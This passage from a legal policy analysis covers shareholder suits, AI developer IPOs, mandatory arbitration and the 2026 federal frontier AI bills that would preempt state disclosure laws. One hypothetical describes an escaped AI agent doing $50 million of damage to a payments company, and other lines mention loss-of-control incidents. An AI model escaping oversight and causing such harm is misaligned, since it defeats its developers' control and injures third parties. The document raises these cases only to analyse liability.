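Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. These suits usually rely on state corporate law, which in Delaware requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

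This duty fits AI safety fairly well, since a board that never asked about loss-of-control incidents might have breached it even if nobody lied to investors. But even a weak monitoring system can be enough to protect directors, because they are liable only for bad faith. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports on a recent derivative suit that accuses Alphabet's directors of ignoring warnings about AI, but those warnings concern copyright and voiceprints, not catastrophic risk.

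### Which developers have public shareholders

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026).

Anthropic may be the next to go public. It filed confidentially on June 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and publicly on October 26. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, says the company has applied to list on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT". The amendment leaves the price blank, and Anthropic can't sell the shares until the registration takes effect.

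OpenAI doesn't appear to have listed its shares. Rule 10b-5 still protects people who buy shares in a private company, but they generally can't use the presumption of reliance from *Basic*, which depends on an efficient public market. Each buyer then has to prove that they relied on the misleading statement, which makes a class action much harder.

If Anthropic completes its offering, Section 11 will cover the safety claims in its registration statement. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the October filing plays down the dangers of AI and mentions existential risk only briefly. Investors would struggle to win on that argument because it is a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Under *Omnicare* (2015), an opinion in a registration statement normally leads to liability only if the company didn't hold it, included a false fact in it, or omitted facts whose absence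 made it misleading. Investors would have a much easier case if Anthropic had falsely stated that it ran a particular test.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Delaware lets shareholders sue to enforce this duty only if they own enough stock, which in a listed company means 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People affected by the company's conduct can't sue to enforce the duty unless they are also shareholders.

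### Arbitration reaches investors

For decades the SEC discouraged companies from going public with rules that forced shareholders into arbitration, which it could do by refusing to speed up approval of their registration statements. It changed this policy on September 17, 2025. Shah, French and colleagues (2025) explain in *SEC Changes Course on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* that such rules will no longer affect whether the SEC speeds up approval.

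SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy. Its bylaws send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, a state court that can't hear Rule 10b-5 cases because only federal courts can hear claims under the 1934 act. Once a court has made a final ruling that the Texas court can't hear a dispute, the bylaws send it to arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the drafters intended this result and disguised it as an ordinary rule about which court to use.

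The bylaws also ban class actions in every forum, which mainly prevents small claims. The investor in the example above would have to bring the $400 claim alone, and that would not be worth doing. At $4 a share, a fund with five million shares would have a $20 million claim and could afford to arbitrate.

Pension funds objected to mandatory arbitration in a letter before the listing, writing that it removes "the lawsuit structure essential to remedying widespread harms" (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect a court challenge, and that SpaceX could instead face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Consumer Finance Monitor lists eight unsettled legal questions, including whether a class-action ban is enforceable outside an arbitration agreement.

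Anthropic would find this arrangement harder to copy because it is incorporated in Delaware, while SpaceX is incorporated in Texas. Delaware requires companies to allow these claims in at least one Delaware court, which effectively prevents mandatory arbitration, according to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*. A company could argue that federal arbitration law preempts the Delaware rule. The SEC took no position on that question.

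A shareholder agreement can't stop the SEC from suing, so the agency would matter more if class actions disappeared. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* compares $3.7 billion from class-action settlements in 2024 with $345 million that investors recovered through SEC enforcement. Labaton is a law firm that represents investors in class actions, and the comparison overstates their advantage over SEC enforcement. The SEC won orders for about $8.2 billion that fiscal year, although a bankrupt cryptocurrency company owed more than half of it and the agency was unlikely to collect much of that share.

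### Private liability or public money

Two cross-country studies reach opposite conclusions about whether public or private enforcement works better. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, asked lawyers in 49 countries how the law would treat a company selling shares to the public for the first time, then used the answers to score each country on required disclosure, how easily investors could recover losses from a misleading prospectus, and the regulator's powers.

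They then compared the scores with measures of the stock market, such as its value relative to the economy and the number of listed companies. Countries with stronger disclosure rules and easier private suits had more developed markets, but the regulator's powers made little difference.

In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, Jackson and Roe (2009) objected that that study's measure of public enforcement would score a regulator with sweeping powers and no staff as highly as one that used its powers. They instead measured regulators' budgets relative to the economy and their staff relative to the population. By this measure, countries with better-funded regulators tended to have more developed markets. Funding mattered about as much as disclosure rules and more than private liability rules.

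Their objection also applies to AI disclosure laws. A study that scored only legal powers would have missed that California's attorney general neglected the Supply Chains Act. La Porta and colleagues measured private enforcement by what the law allows too, so neither study compares how many suits investors brought.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in both studies. A country with a large stock market has more reason to fund a regulator and more investors to demand favorable liability rules. Both studies measure whether markets grew, not whether companies behaved safely, and a law could reassure investors while doing nothing for people outside the company.

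Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016) came closer to establishing cause and effect by studying European Union rules on market abuse and disclosure, which member countries adopted at different times. Trading became easier and cheaper after countries adopted the rules, and it improved more where governments implemented and enforced them more strictly. The similar AI disclosure laws passed by California, New York and Illinois could likewise have quite different effects depending on how much money and staff each attorney general commits to enforcing them.

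## Federal frontier AI bills of 2026

Congress could replace state enforcement of frontier AI disclosure laws or add a federal system on top of it. As of early December 2026, members had proposed several bills, but Congress had passed none. The biggest question for SB 53 and the RAISE Act is whether federal law will preempt, or displace, them. If Congress preempts a state's disclosure duty, the state's attorney general can no longer sue to enforce it.

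### The proposals

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft relied on audits by private organizations and gave no federal agency the power to veto a model's release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. It would have provided $100 million a year for federal standard-setting and oversight of the auditors. It would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan significant criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

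In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Two more proposals followed in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the December proposals with the revised FRONTIER Act.

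| Proposal | Who would enforce it | New private suits | Stronger state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | A federal agency overseeing private auditors | None reported | Three-year preemption, with conflicting accounts of its reach |
| FRONTIER Act, July | US attorney general, state attorneys general who opt in, Commerce Secretary | Only a narrow one against auditors | Displaced |
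| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in the Commerce Department | None reported | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator, which must approve a model before release | None reported | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | New Commerce regulator, with government evaluators inside companies | Apparently, for harm a model does to third parties | Survive |
| October House draft | Injured people, through the courts | Easier suits for harm | Not reported |

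Hashim and colleagues don't give the penalties in the three newest proposals or say whether state attorneys general could sue under them. The July FRONTIER text covers both points in detail.

### Federal penalties, state plaintiffs

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53 but gives enforcers considerably more power.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
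| Who can sue over disclosure | California's attorney general | US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Court orders to comply | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Penalties for smaller frontier developers | No | Yes, for the duties they have |
| False statements | Materially false, unless honest and reasonable | Knowingly false, in a transparency report |
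| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | Normally not reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Normally not reportable | Reportable |
| Who receives incident reports | State emergency office | Commerce Department and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, for large developers |

Daily penalties matter most when a required document is missing. If a framework were missing for 90 days, the maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act would clearly be $90 million, while SB 53 leaves the maximum unclear. The attack on Hugging Face would probably also have been reportable under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill's definition of an incident includes any loss of control over a frontier model.

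The federal bill also defines a large developer differently, as a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded startup could meet that test long before it reached SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

The FRONTIER Act is weaker than SB 53 against careless falsehoods because the government would have to prove that the developer knew a statement was inaccurate or misleading.

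Letting every state attorney general opt in could make enforcement much more likely. If ten opted in, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of suing over a particular breach, the chance of at least one suit would be about 40 percent. The true figure would be lower, because in practice they would see the same reports and talk to each other.

The US attorney general would have priority over the states. A state would normally have to give notice before suing, and the federal government could intervene in the state's case. If the US attorney general sued first, no state could start a case under the act over the same violations while the federal case was pending. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's case on those violations.

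This would let the federal government protect a favored company. The Justice Department could sue a developer, which would halt a state's $90 million claim, and then settle for $1 million. The state's case would resume only if the court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits, and a settlement might well count as such a decision. The president can also fire the US attorney general, while most state attorneys general answer to voters. But the federal government would have to file a public case to block a state, not just ignore a violation.

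The bill does more about technical capacity than any of the state laws. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". These auditors would get unredacted records and access to systems and staff. They would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, and could refer violations to the US attorney general and to states that opt in.

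If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, violating a suspension order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

The FRONTIER Act would make auditors immune from suits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A private plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence and couldn't use discovery until the auditor had had a chance to seek dismissal. The bill relies mainly on the threat of losing a license to keep auditors careful, not on private suits like those that underwriters face under Section 11. The immunity might be necessary to persuade anyone to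 do the job, since a billion-dollar claim could bankrupt most auditing firms.

### Suits for harm and suits over disclosure

Several proposals would help private plaintiffs who sue over harm that an AI system caused, but none appears to let them sue a developer for failing to publish a framework or for lying in one.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The October draft from a House Democrat would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators is pushing for civil and criminal liability over the misuse of advanced models.

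In the earlier example, an escaped agent did $50 million of damage to a payments company. Under a liability rule like the SAFE AI Act's, the company could presumably sue the developer for that amount, whether or not the developer had promised to monitor its agents. If the developer had made the same false promise but no agent had escaped, nobody would have a claim for harm, although the public would have been just as badly informed.

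Liability for harm could still make developers more honest indirectly. A company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to run the tests it advertises, and an injured plaintiff can use discovery to find out whether it did. Liability works poorly for the worst risks, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer is worth.

Sen. Blackburn's proposal would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to a summary from her office. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes what appears to be the same bill as creating a private right of action and making developers responsible for reasonably foreseeable harms. It would also weaken the contract terms that developers use to limit their liability. If the bill passed, Californians could gain a new right to sue over injuries, and their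 attorney general could lose the power to enforce SB 53's disclosure rules.

### What preemption would do to the state laws

Accounts of the June draft conflict on whether it would preempt state frontier AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," wording that sounds broad enough to cover SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that existing state frontier laws would survive. It also cited Trahan's office as saying that the draft would preempt AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law.

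The July bill had a narrower clause with a clearer target. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples. California might argue that a 2025 law isn't "new", but the sponsors evidently meant to displace it.

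Bonta could then no longer collect SB 53's penalty for a false framework or a missing report. He could opt in to the federal system and sue for larger penalties, subject to the Justice Department's priority. New York's attorney general would lose the power to seek penalties of up to $3 million for later violations, and the state's new AI office would lose most of its work on frontier models. If preemption began immediately, there could be months when no law required developers to publish a framework, because they would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal one.

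SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive, because the summary doesn't list retaliation among the preempted subjects. An employee fired for reporting a false framework could still sue, even if California could no longer punish the developer for the framework.

The July bill would also preserve generally applicable laws, which should include the UCL and ordinary injury law. A family could still claim that a developer's carelessness caused a death, or a subscriber that a false safety statement was fraudulent. Bonta's suit against OpenAI should also survive, since it apparently relies on the UCL and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The rule that pauses state cases covers only suits brought under the FRONTIER Act, so it wouldn't stop Bonta's suit.

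A preempted duty under SB 53 could no longer support a UCL claim that a business practice was "unlawful". But a plaintiff might try to base the claim on the FRONTIER Act instead, citing *Rose v. Bank of America*. A developer would answer that Congress had chosen public enforcers and set detailed rules about which of them goes first, and that private suits would disrupt this system. This argument is stronger than the one available under SB 53, because federal law can override the UCL.

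The three newest proposals would avoid most of these problems. None of them would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

### The White House and the courts

In December 2025, President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress by issuing an executive order. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and it threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government must persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* lists an article by Oliver Sylvain predicting that the order would fail in court. No court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and New York was still preparing in November to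 enforce its law.

Manatt reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt state AI laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the administration was also skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Shortly before the House draft bill was released, an executive order made federal reviews of new models voluntary.

The administration has since become more demanding. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would make the administration's current approach official. That approach rests on presidential policy, which can change much faster than a statute and which state attorneys general cannot enforce.

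### Who wants what

State attorneys general have mostly defended their own powers. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 opposed a federal ban on state AI laws (NAAG, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). In September 2026 Arizona's Kris Mayes, who later sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, joined an appeal urging Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI Development*).

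Many AI companies favor preemption because they don't want to follow different rules in each state. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the FRONTIER Act, also argued for uniform standards in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office.

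In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other safety groups, including Encode, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding standards set by the federal government, mandatory independent audits and continued power for states to go further. The letter includes no request for private suits over disclosure.

Those groups disagreed somewhat about the July bill. ARI published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). According to Capitol Releases, Encode's Nathan Calvin called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft, and AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed its narrower preemption.

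### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends early that month will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The new Democratic majority makes a weak federal law that preempts SB 53 less likely. But Democrats will still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Preemption could return as a condition of a deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design models to prevent catastrophic risks, would let the federal government block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws.

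Republicans aren't united on preemption either. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner. Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three newest proposals. Obernolte hasn't formally joined Trahan's revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Until then, state attorneys general would remain the main enforcers of frontier AI disclosure.
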